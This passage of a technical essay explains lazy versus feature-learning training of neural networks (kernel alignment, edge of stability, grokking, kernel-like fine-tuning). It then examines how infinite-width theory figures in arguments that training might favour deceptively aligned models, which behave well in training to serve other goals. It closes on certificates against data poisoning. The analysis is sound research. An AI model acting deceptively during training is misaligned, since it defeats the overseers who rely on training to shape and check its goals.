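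Kernel-target alignment measures how well a kernel suits a task. For the three-point kernel matrix from the first section, it is 0.91 for the smooth pattern of answers, 0.37 for the tilt and 0.20 for the zigzag. If the alignment rises during training, the kernel is adapting to the answers. A high value at the start means only that the network may not need to learn features. With a single training example, the alignment always equals 1, so it can't distinguish the rows of the table above.

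The linearisation error is the measure closest to the definition of lazy training. One can measure it by putting the trained parameters into the Taylor expansion, as in the table, or by training a separate linearised model, and then comparing the outputs with the real network's. Separate training can fail for reasons unrelated to feature learning, as it did when the linearised AlexNet failed to fit its training images. Using the trained parameters avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that linear training would have found them.

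### Changing the output scale

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, mapped the boundary between the regimes by training the same kind of network at many output scales $\alpha$. In their main experiments, they trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to sort 10,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST into two groups. They subtracted each network's initial output and varied $\alpha$ over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths $n$.

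The kernel change depended on width and output scale only through the product $\sqrt n\,\alpha$. When this product was around 1, the kernel changed by about as much as its own size. When it was much larger, the change shrank in proportion to $1/(\sqrt n\,\alpha)$, and above about 1,000 the test error matched that of a network with its kernel frozen at initialisation. After rescaling, the test-error curves for different widths also coincided, and the boundary between the regimes was the same.

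Geiger and colleagues explain the boundary by comparing two speeds. They divide the loss by $\alpha^2$, so that lazy training takes about one unit of time at any large $\alpha$. The hidden activations need a time of about

$$t_1=\sqrt n\,\alpha$$

to change by order one. At width 10,000 with $\alpha=1$, $t_1$ is 100, so the network fits its data when the activations have moved by only about 1%. With $\alpha=0.001$, $t_1$ is 0.1, and the activations change before a lazy network could have fitted the data. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$, the two times are equal at every width, and this is the mean-field scaling.

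The same argument explains why performance can get worse beyond some width, even after averaging over random starts. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, the product $\sqrt n\,\alpha$ grows with the width and the network becomes lazy.

Accuracy doesn't reveal which regime a network trained in, because neither regime is always more accurate. In comparisons using 10,000 training images, fully connected networks did better in the lazy regime on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters and CIFAR-10. Feature learning did better for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and for fully connected networks when the researchers reduced the MNIST images to their first ten principal components. The result for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST was unclear. The same group later varied the amount of data for a convolutional network on MNIST. The error fell as a power of the number of training images, with exponent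 1/2 under feature learning and 1/3 under lazy training, so halving it took 4 times as much data under feature learning and 8 times as much under lazy training.

### Curvature that rises during training

Another test uses the curvature of the loss. For squared loss, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters, called the Hessian, is

$$H=J^{\top}J+\sum_i r_i\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i;\theta),$$

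where $J$ lists the output gradients on the training examples and $r_i$ is the error on example $i$. A linearised model has a constant $J$ and no second derivatives, so its Hessian never changes. The largest eigenvalue of $J^{\top}J$ is also the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Once the network fits its data, the errors are near zero and the largest eigenvalue of $H$, known as the sharpness, is that of the kernel. If the sharpness has grown substantially by then, the kernel has changed.

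In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent on the full dataset and found that the sharpness kept rising for as long as training was stable. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to imitate gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, a factor of about 350.

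Cross-entropy loss can't explain such a rise either. Under this loss, the curvature of a linearised model does vary, because it depends on the predicted probabilities. But if the model starts by giving ten classes equal probability, its sharpness can grow at most fivefold.

With ordinary step sizes, sharpness stops rising at a predictable level. On a quadratic loss with curvature $s$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta s$. If $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1 and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With $\eta=0.01$ the threshold is 200, and at a sharpness of 210 the error would grow about 117-fold in 50 steps.

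Cohen and colleagues tested this case on a small fully connected network. Its sharpness climbed to 200, the parameters began to oscillate, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training then recovered, with the loss falling unevenly and the sharpness hovering at or just above 200. They call this behaviour the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 once the network had reached the edge, and the sharpness immediately started rising again. A fixed linearisation can't reproduce any of this, because its sharpness stays at its initial value and training either converges or diverges. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among deep learning's simple empirical laws.

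Sharpening became weaker as Cohen and colleagues widened the networks, which fits the kernel theory where its assumptions hold. Sharpening was also weaker for shallow networks and easy tasks.

Flat or falling sharpness is much weaker evidence for lazy training than rising sharpness is against it. Under cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the end of training, even while the largest kernel eigenvalue keeps rising. Nearly all practical training uses random batches, which also slow the rise in sharpness. In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, Agarwala and Pennington (2024) found that a different stability limit applies with small batches, and that it depends on the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, not just the largest.

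Rising sharpness rules out a fixed linearisation, but it does not prove that a network has learned anything useful. In *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022) studied models that are quadratic in their parameters, with random coefficients and no network structure. The sharpness of these models also rose and settled near the edge of stability. One needs other measurements to tell whether a network's new kernel suits the task better.

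### Grokking as late feature learning

In some experiments, a network fits its training data early but does not start to generalise to new data until much later. Researchers call this grokking, and first saw it in small transformers learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that such a network first trains lazily and only later learns features.

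Their main example is a task with $D$-dimensional Gaussian inputs and the target $y=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$, where $\beta$ is a hidden direction. The network is

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(h)=h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2.$$

The network's nonlinearity has a linear part and a quadratic part, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the quadratic part. The kernel at initialisation strongly favours linear functions, so learning the target with this kernel would take on the order of $D^2$ examples, far more than a network that learns features needs. With a dataset between these two sizes, the network can generalise only after its features change.

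The output depends on the weights only through their average, $\bar w$, and the average of their outer products, $M$:

$$f(x)=\alpha\,\bar w\cdot x+\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\,x^{\top}Mx.$$

Kumar and colleagues could therefore follow the learned function exactly. The network first fit the training data using the linear term, which raised the test loss because the target has no linear part. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, $M$ began to align with $\beta$, the linear term shrank, and the test loss fell.

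In this model one can also read the learned feature directly from the kernel, which contains the term $\epsilon^2(x\cdot x')\,x^{\top}Mx'$. At the start $M$ is the identity matrix, so the term treats all directions alike. In a fully successful run $M$ becomes proportional to $\beta\beta^{\top}$, and the term becomes proportional to $(x\cdot x')(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')$. Someone who didn't know the hidden direction $\beta$ could therefore recover it from the trained kernel. This is easy because the formula has only one matrix to inspect. A large network's kernel has no such formula, so its main eigenfunctions would still need interpreting.

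Several controls support the explanation. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and a small enough $\alpha$ removed it. Reducing $\epsilon$, which makes the initial kernel less suited to the target, also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn better features. Kumar and colleagues also used eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix as the training labels. With the top eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised.

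They removed grokking from an MNIST classifier and from a one-layer transformer on modular addition by changing $\alpha$ alone. They also found grokking under plain gradient descent without weight decay, while the overall size of the weights grew. Earlier explanations relied on weights shrinking late in training, so those explanations can't cover every case.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) reports that in modular addition the empirical NTK changes drastically after the network has overfitted. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses two phases of training, in which the network first approaches the lazy solution quickly and then drifts slowly towards the solution that feature learning favours.

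### Grokking without a change of regime

Delayed generalisation can also occur when the features never change. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found it in linear models and Gaussian processes. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it can occur in ridge regression with a fixed feature map, where the kernel stays constant throughout training.

Suppose the correct answer is always zero, and a linear model with more parameters than examples starts with random weights. The data quickly correct the weights along the directions that the training inputs cover, but only weight decay removes the random starting values in the other directions. If the data act at rate 1 and weight decay at rate 0.001, the squared training error falls to 1% of its initial value by time 2.3, while the error from the uncovered directions takes until about 2,300. Xu and colleagues proved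 that a small enough weight decay can make the delay between the two arbitrarily long. Such a model would pass every test for lazy training while its loss curves showed grokking.

Transformers raise a different problem, because changing $\alpha$ may affect more than the regime. With squared loss and plain gradient descent, the gradient grows like $\alpha^2$, so Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep runs comparable. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) point out in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that this correction fails for cross-entropy loss with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so at $\alpha=10$ the correction just makes them about 100 times smaller.

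They trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and found that a larger $\alpha$ delayed grokking with the correction, while a smaller $\alpha$ delayed it with a constant learning rate. They also found that features changed continuously throughout training, which doesn't fit a long lazy phase followed by a switch. Moving the layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, also changed the delay dramatically. These results are a serious objection to the transformer evidence, but they don't affect the polynomial task, where the correction is valid and the change in features is directly visible.

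The presence or absence of grokking alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a network changed regime. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) lists three possibilities when no grokking occurs: the network stayed lazy, it learned features so early that no gap opened, or it learned features that don't generalise.

### How long an early verdict lasts

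A network that tests as lazy early in training may still learn features later. Geiger and colleagues found that even in the feature-learning regime, training is linear well before $t_1$. In the image classifiers that Vyas and colleagues studied, the kernel barely changed for half an epoch, then kept changing for most of training.

If training continues after the loss has become small, weight decay keeps moving the parameters, so the kernel can still change. Xu and colleagues cite a general analysis in which this later phase takes a time proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, that is on the order of 10,000 steps. With $\lambda=0.001$, it is on the order of a million, so the kernel could look settled for hundreds of thousands of steps and still change later.

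Watching the loss isn't a safe substitute for repeating the measurements, because loss curves may not show feature learning at all. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) studied kernel machines that update their features between fits, and found that the features could improve while neither training nor test loss did. These machines differ from neural networks, which need a non-zero training loss to learn.

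### Language models and fine-tuning

Language models go through at least two stages of training, and the regime can differ between them. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses large amounts of text. If it were lazy, it would not help with later tasks, as Yang and Hu proved for the kernel limit. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular task, often with little data. It starts from the pretrained weights, so the relevant linearisation is around those weights.

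The first section's example, $f(x)=a\,w\,x$, shows the difference. In its training run, the output at $x=1$ reached 4 and the kernel grew from 2 to 8. Suppose that run was pretraining, and fine-tuning then raises the output to 4.1. The kernel grows to 8.2, an increase of 2.5%, so fine-tuning is nearly linear even though the kernel is about four times its value at random initialisation. If fine-tuning had to raise the output to 8 instead, the kernel would double.

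In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested whether real fine-tuning is linear in this sense. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model pretrained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They turned each task into a missing-word problem by adding a prompt. For a film review, the prompt could be "It was ___", and the review's class would depend on whether the model gave "great" or "terrible" the higher probability.

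They required three things before they called fine-tuning kernel-like:

- A kernel classifier using the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linearised model recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average relative distance between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning is below 2.

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning was consistently kernel-like on 8 of them. The table compares accuracies for five tasks, with plain stochastic gradient descent.

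| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 examples | Kernel, 16 examples | Fine-tuned, 64 examples | Kernel, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 93.3% | 93.2% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, mixed sources (MNLI) | 59.2% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 60.4% |

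Fine-tuning was consistently not kernel-like on TREC, SNLI, MNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and MPQA (the polarity of short phrases). Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompts for these tasks were unnatural. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and the SNLI and MNLI prompts joined two sentences ungrammatically with the word "Maybe". They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but a direct comparison supports the idea that prompts matter. On some tasks, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with a prompt but by up to 16 points without one.

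According to their theory, a prompt that makes the task resemble pretraining keeps the model's initial errors small, so training moves the parameters only a little. Initial error plays the same role in the criterion $\kappa$ of Chizat and colleagues. The theorem assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task perfectly. The experiments only partly fit this explanation. RoBERTa began near chance on several tasks that the kernel could solve, including paraphrase detection, and well above chance on SNLI and MNLI, where the kernel did badly.

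The thresholds are also lenient, and Malladi and colleagues say they chose them by hand for ease of presentation. A kernel entry that triples has changed by twice its original size, which is right at the limit. In the two-parameter model with $\alpha=1$, the linearisation recovers 62% of the change in output and would pass, although the kernel grows fivefold. The results on film and customer reviews are convincing mainly because the kernel's accuracy is so close to fine-tuning's. But accuracy isn't enough by itself, because the kernel also did well on a news-topic task where fine-tuning with Adam wasn't kernel-like, probably because the best results came from a larger learning rate.

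### Adapters and longer fine-tuning

Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, leave each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and add a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. In the version that Malladi and colleagues analyse, $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero. The gradient with respect to $A$ is then $B^{\top}$ times the gradient with respect to $W$, which is a random projection to fewer dimensions. The NTK is an inner product of gradients, and random projections approximately preserve inner products if enough dimensions remain, so the adapters have nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. This explains why LoRA can do as well as full fine-tuning, but only when full fine-tuning is kernel-like.

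One can also use the kernel without assuming it stays constant. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland do this in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025) to track how each training step on one answer changes the probabilities of others. They use this to explain why long training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can make even the preferred answers less likely. The explanation needs the kernel at each step, so its success wouldn't show that fine-tuning is lazy.

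Malladi and colleagues tested only short fine-tuning of one small model on classification tasks. Long fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take many more steps and may require behaviour far from what the model already does, and both make a fixed linearisation less likely to hold. Even where fine-tuning is nearly linear, the kernel depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so theorems about the kernels of randomly initialised networks, such as the limits for rotation-invariant kernels, don't carry over.

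## Which arguments about AI misalignment used infinite-width theory?

Infinite-width theory entered arguments about misalignment mainly through the claim that gradient descent finds a function about as often as random sampling of the parameters would. If random networks mostly compute simple functions, training should favour simple solutions, and some people argue that deceptive solutions are simple. The original evidence for the sampling claim comes from wide networks on small tasks, where a network hardly needs to learn features. Beren Millidge and Paul Christiano rely less on the theory. Millidge's suggestion that networks are almost linear inside has better support from other evidence, and Christiano treats the lazy regime only as a test case for alignment methods.

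### Training as random sampling

One could in principle train a network by guessing. Draw all its parameters at random, check whether it classifies every training example correctly, and draw again if it doesn't. This procedure, known as Guess and Check, is hopelessly slow but easy to analyse. It finds each function in proportion to its volume $P(f)$, the probability that a random network computes it. For a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, the chance of ending with $f$ is

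$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total volume of all functions that fit. If random networks compute one of these functions a thousand times as often as another, Guess and Check finds it a thousand times as often.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that these volumes strongly favour simple functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on random batches, finds functions roughly in proportion to their volumes. They treated a function as a list of yes-or-no labels on a test set. A test set of 100 images allows about $10^{30}$ such lists, so if many training runs end at the same one, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. For each setting they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, usually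 stopping as soon as the training error reached zero, and counted how often each list appeared.

The counts correlated closely with estimates of $P_B$, which varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for tasks that included digits, clothing images and film reviews, and for Adam and other variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that volume is the main reason networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings have only a second-order effect.

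This matters for the debate about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger considers both high path dependence, where the result of training depends on the order in which a model learns things, and low path dependence, where training ends at much the same solution whatever the order. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of his argument, states that deceptively aligned models are simpler than genuinely aligned ones, so gradient descent's simplicity bias favours them, but it calls these claims somewhat speculative. Hubinger's argument needs a simplicity bias but not infinite width. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about the same danger, cites Mingard and colleagues' result as a possible source of such a bias, but adds that he hasn't investigated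 it in any depth.

With that result as the source, the argument has four premises:

| Premise | Does it depend on the kernel regime? |
|---|---|
| Random networks mostly compute simple functions | No, but it depends on the architecture and initialisation |
| Gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their volume | **Yes**, in the original evidence, which takes the volumes from the infinite-width limit |
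| The simpler of two solutions has the larger volume | Partly, because volumes change with width |
| A deceptive model is simpler than an aligned one | No |

The second premise uses infinite-width theory because the volumes are far too small to measure by random sampling. Mingard and colleagues estimated them with the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide random network, and they chose wide layers to stay close to that limit. But a network sampled in this limit has no learned features. A fixed number of training examples constrains a sum over infinitely many neurons but barely constrains any single neuron, so the hidden layers look the same as they would without the training data.

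The agreement therefore shows that on these tasks SGD finds much the same functions as a model that can't learn features. That isn't surprising on small binary tasks, where fixed kernels often do well. The agreement doesn't show whether the volumes still predict which functions SGD finds when a task requires new features.

### The 2021 exchange about features

The pseudonymous writer interstice raised this doubt in *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong. Following Yang and Hu, the post argues that a kernel model can't develop features on one task and reuse them on another, because its hidden neurons compute the same functions throughout training. A car detector, for instance, would have to exist in the random network before training. Sampling very wide networks at random has the same defect, so interstice doubted that Mingard and colleagues'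 result would extend to complex tasks.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked how the output could change if the functions the neurons computed didn't. The reply was the scaling argument that the output changes by order one while each hidden activation changes only by order $1/\sqrt n$. Wentworth objected that this described a single gradient step, which isn't enough to fit the training data. When interstice pointed to the proof by Jacot and colleagues, which covers many steps, Wentworth accepted the theorem but still doubted what it implied.

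His reason was that the features useful for transfer might not be individual neurons. Interpretability researchers often look at linear combinations of activations, $\sum_j c_jh_j$, and a theorem about single neurons might miss these. Suppose each $c_j$ has size $1/\sqrt n$, and each neuron contributes a term of size $1/n$ to the change in the sum. If the signs of the $c_j$ match the directions in which the activations move, the $n$ terms add up to order one. If the signs are random, the total is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

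Wentworth was right that some combinations change, and interstice conceded this. The output's gradient gives one combination that changes as much as the output does. But interstice maintained that nearly all combinations don't change. Wentworth expected principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to pick out the ones that do. It wouldn't in the infinite-width limit, because its results depend only on the inner products of activations, whose relative change approaches zero.

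Wentworth had a more general reason for suspicion. Kernels seemed to perform about as well as networks, so if kernels couldn't learn features, transfer in real networks would have nothing to do with what makes those networks good at their original task. He thought it more likely that the theorem had been misread. In reply, interstice said that kernels had matched networks only on fairly simple tasks.

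His objection about transfer itself led to a larger concession. Even with a fixed kernel, training on one task changes the starting point for the next, and when many functions fit the data, the starting point influences which one the model reaches. interstice admitted being careless and weakened the claim to say that a fixed kernel does the minimum possible amount of transfer.

Let $g$ be the function learned on the first task and $t$ the target of the second. The formula for the end of kernel training implies that the error remaining after training on the second task equals the error of ordinary kernel regression on the difference $t-g$. If the tasks are identical, the difference is zero and transfer is perfect. If the second task reverses every answer, so that $t=-g$, the difference is $-2g$, and the squared error is four times what it would be without any earlier training. By contrast,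 a network that had learned to detect eyes on the first task could reuse its detector in both cases.

They also looked for experiments, and Wentworth found a study that seemed to show transfer with the NTK, but its researchers had pretrained the network in the ordinary way before computing the kernel. interstice cited the gaps that Samarin and colleagues had measured between networks and their linearisations, and Wentworth said this moved him moderately towards the view that NTKs don't learn features. Those gaps don't isolate the effect of difficulty, so later learning curves and theorems about sample complexity support interstice's position better.

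### Sampling networks of finite width

Defenders of the sampling picture could drop the infinite-width limit. In a related discussion, one of them argued that features matter because they let a narrow network express a function compactly, not because they improve its inductive bias, so a very wide network with random hidden layers would generalise just as well. The defender called this a conjecture, and it is false in general. An infinitely wide kernel model can express the cubic target along one hidden direction, but it needs far more examples to learn that target than a network that learns features.

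The case for random sampling at finite width is stronger. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko explain the basic reasoning in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). If a random network computes the target function with probability $p$, Guess and Check needs about $1/p$ guesses. In effect, it chooses among about $1/p$ functions, and the number of examples it needs to choose well grows only like $\log(1/p)$.

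If a single neuron has to find one direction in 1,000 dimensions, a random direction falls within 0.1 radians of the right one with probability roughly $10^{-1000}$. By this rough calculation, Guess and Check would need an impossible number of guesses but only a few thousand examples, since the natural logarithm of $10^{1000}$ is about 2,300. Sampling an infinitely wide network would need hundreds of millions of examples for the cubic target. Width therefore strongly affects which functions have a large volume, so volumes from the infinite-width limit can't stand in for those of a narrow network.

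Experiments on finite networks have given mixed results. Pakman and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein (2024) ran Guess and Check with at most 32 training examples and got networks that generalised worse than those trained by SGD. Another group used a simulation method from physics on larger datasets and found that, in many of its models, most of the parameter volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalised at least as well as those trained by SGD.

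Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either 1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights and therefore $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings, too many to count, so they estimated the number $g(A,Q)$ of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$ by a random walk. Each step flips a few weights and accepts the new network with probability

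$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the new network's accuracies. After each step the current estimate for the pair just visited goes up, which steers the walk towards rarer pairs. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the increments shrink and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, the value of $Q$ with the largest count is the test accuracy that random sampling would almost always give.

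They ran this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST on three architectures. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the dataset grew. This supports a version of the volume argument that doesn't need infinite width. Pakman and colleagues note that the assumptions of Mingard and colleagues don't directly apply to finite networks.

The experiment still falls far short of establishing the premise that the argument about deception depends on. It used a tiny dataset of six hundred images and networks with binary weights, which are unusual. It also compared accuracies, whereas Mingard and colleagues compared individual functions. Two models with the same test accuracy can behave differently in situations outside the test set, as a deceptive model and an honest one would.

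Theorists have proved that randomly sampled networks can generalise. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), earlier proofs covered noise-free labels, or noisy labels for networks with binary weights, but not deep networks with continuous weights and noisy labels in general. These proofs don't show that gradient descent resembles random sampling. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose give an efficient way to estimate the volume around a trained network within which its behaviour stays similar. This gives a lower bound on the total volume of that behaviour, since similar networks may also exist elsewhere in parameter space. If researchers had an honest and a deceptive model that did equally well in training, they could compare the two local volumes without assuming infinite width.

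### Simple functions with small volumes

Suppose gradient descent does follow volume. It still doesn't follow that training prefers the simplest solution. When a commenter on the 2021 post asked why the kernel limit couldn't amount to a preference for simple functions, interstice separated two claims:

- (A) Every function with a large volume is simple.
- (B) Every simple function has a large volume.

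Claim A is easy to prove. Suppose a random network computes some function with probability $2^{-20}$. At most $2^{20}$ functions can be that likely, so a list of them needs only 20 bits to specify this function's position. Those 20 bits, plus a fixed program that describes the network and generates the list, identify the function. A function with a large volume therefore has a short description. This argument, known as the Levin bound, works at any width and for almost any computable way of turning parameters into functions.

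Claim B has no such proof, and for kernels it can fail badly. The parity of 21 bits takes one line to describe, but a fully connected NTK needs more than half a million examples to learn it even roughly. In the thread, interstice agreed with the commenter's description of the kernel limit as a "pseudosimplicity prior", which may neglect important classes of simple functions. Ordinary networks are also hard to train on parity, so feature learning alone doesn't make claim B true.

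The argument that training favours deception because deception is simple depends on a fairly precise form of claim B. Suppose every function with a description of $C$ bits had a volume between $2^{-2C}$ and $2^{-C}$, so that both claims held. A 150-bit solution could then be about $10^{15}$ times as likely as a 100-bit one, because their volumes could be $2^{-150}$ and $2^{-200}$. The same problem affects the reassuring argument that training finds honest behaviour because honesty is simpler.

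*A brief note on simplicity bias* argues in the opposite direction. If trained networks tend to find simple functions in practice, and if they find each function about as often as random sampling would, then random sampling must favour simple functions too. This inference about architectures is sound, but it starts from the observed simplicity of trained networks, so it can't predict what a new kind of training will produce.

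Volumes also matter for counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes these as reasoning that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X. One example is the claim that the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. The conclusion depends on the volume of each goal. If a thousand harmful goals each have a volume of $10^{-9}$ and one harmless goal has a volume of $10^{-5}$, random sampling finds the harmless goal ten times as often as all the harmful ones together. With other volumes, it would find harmful goals more often. Infinite-width theory lets us estimate volumes for labels on a small test set, in networks that don't learn features, but it provides no way to assign a volume to a goal.

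### Networks that are almost linear

Beren Millidge drew a more hopeful conclusion in *DL models are secretly linear* (2023). He suggested that networks represent concepts as directions in their hidden activation space, so that simple linear operations can add, remove or strengthen a concept. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on trained networks. For example, linear classifiers can detect many concepts from a network's activations, and deleting a linear subspace often removes a concept.

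If Millidge is right, people could measure a concept's direction while a model runs and perhaps build a lie detector, or they could suppress a dangerous tendency directly. He calls this a best case for understanding and controlling networks.

Millidge gives NTK theory as one of six reasons for expecting linearity, because the parameters of larger networks move less during training, so linearisations describe those networks better. But the theory concerns functions that are linear in their parameters, while his hypothesis concerns how activations represent concepts. When commenters on the LessWrong version, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, asked which kind of linearity he meant, he said he meant linearity in the space of hidden features, not in the mapping from input to output.

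Another commenter cited Vyas and colleagues, who found that the kernels of real networks keep changing and that fixed kernels can't match the networks' learning curves. Millidge agreed that the NTK explanation is "bad in its specifics", though he still found it useful at a coarse level. His hypothesis loses little without it, because hidden activations in the kernel limit stay as they were in the random network, so training couldn't create a direction for truthfulness. If a network learns to represent a concept linearly, that is evidence of feature learning.

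Some of his evidence does concern parameters. People can often add the weight changes from two fine-tuned versions of a model and get both effects. If fine-tuning is lazy around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, the linearisation predicts this:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_1+\Delta_2)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_1+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_2.$$

Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning was nearly linear in this way on 8 of 14 tasks. When the kernel changes a lot, as it may in long fine-tuning, there is less reason to expect the effects to be additive.

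Millidge guessed that feature representations are about 90% linear and called the number completely uncalibrated. Even a small nonlinear remainder could matter for a lie detector. A commenter cited work on erasing concepts from representations, in which one kind of nonlinear method could remove nonlinear components but another kind could still detect them. Millidge warned that training a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations, where linear tools would miss it. This risk doesn't depend on the kernel regime, and a network that learns features can change its representations more than a lazy one can.

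### The lazy regime as a test case

Infinite-width theory made Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wary of intuitions in which a network builds up structure slowly, because in the lazy regime everything is in some sense present at the start and training changes the weights only slightly. He suggested checking that an alignment method still works in that regime.

A method might check for signs of deception by comparing each hidden neuron before and after training. In a lazy network of width 10,000, training changes a typical activation by only about 1% but can change the output completely. The method would therefore find nothing unusual in any neuron, whatever the network had learned to do. This case would disprove any claim that the method works for every network trained by gradient descent.

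Christiano's use of the theory assumes only that lazy training is possible, which Jacot and colleagues proved for very wide networks, so it remains valid even though most networks learn features. Passing the test proves little, however, because a method could work in the lazy regime and fail once features change. He doubted that a proposal designed for the NTK would apply directly to ordinary networks, and thought it would be at most a suggestive hint. He noted that practical networks have many training examples relative to their width and benefit from many gradient steps, so one can't ignore the difficulties of long training.

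The test can also be too strict, because a method that relies on visible changes in features might fail it and still work well on the networks people actually train. Christiano accepts this drawback because he prefers methods that hold up in the worst case, and he thinks many alignment difficulties would be much the same even if people found AI systems by searching through random programs. Fine-tuning could make this worst case arise in practice. If a pretrained model already has the features for some dangerous behaviour, a short and nearly linear round of fine-tuning could bring out that behaviour without noticeably changing the features.

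## Do guarantees proved in the kernel regime protect real networks?

A guarantee proved in the kernel regime protects a real network only if the network stays close enough to its kernel, and nobody has shown this for ordinary networks. The most developed guarantees are certificates against poisoned training data. They hold for infinitely wide networks, but for finite ones they hold only up to an error of unknown size. There are three possible reasons to trust such a tool on a finite network:

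| Reason for trust | Typical use | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proves that the network trains lazily | Poisoning certificates for very wide networks | The proof may need an impractical width |
| Engineers build the model to be linear in its parameters | Linearised fine-tuning | The model may be less accurate, and its features come from earlier training |
| Someone tests the tool's output against retraining | Tracing predictions to training examples | The tests may miss rare failures |

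### Turning retraining into an optimisation problem

In a data-poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model's training data to change its predictions. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration that 60 dollars would have been enough to poison several commonly used web-scale datasets. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a given size can change a particular prediction.

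Such a proof is hard because every possible attack leads to a different trained network. An attacker who flips two of 20 binary labels has 190 options, few enough to retrain the network on each, but with 50,000 labels there are about 1.25 billion.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, used the NTK to avoid retraining. They relied on a 2021 result by Chen and colleagues about networks trained with a soft-margin loss, which penalises outputs that are wrong or only narrowly right. At infinite width, such a network ends up as a support vector machine with the network's NTK as its kernel. For labels $y_i=\pm1$, its output is

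$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

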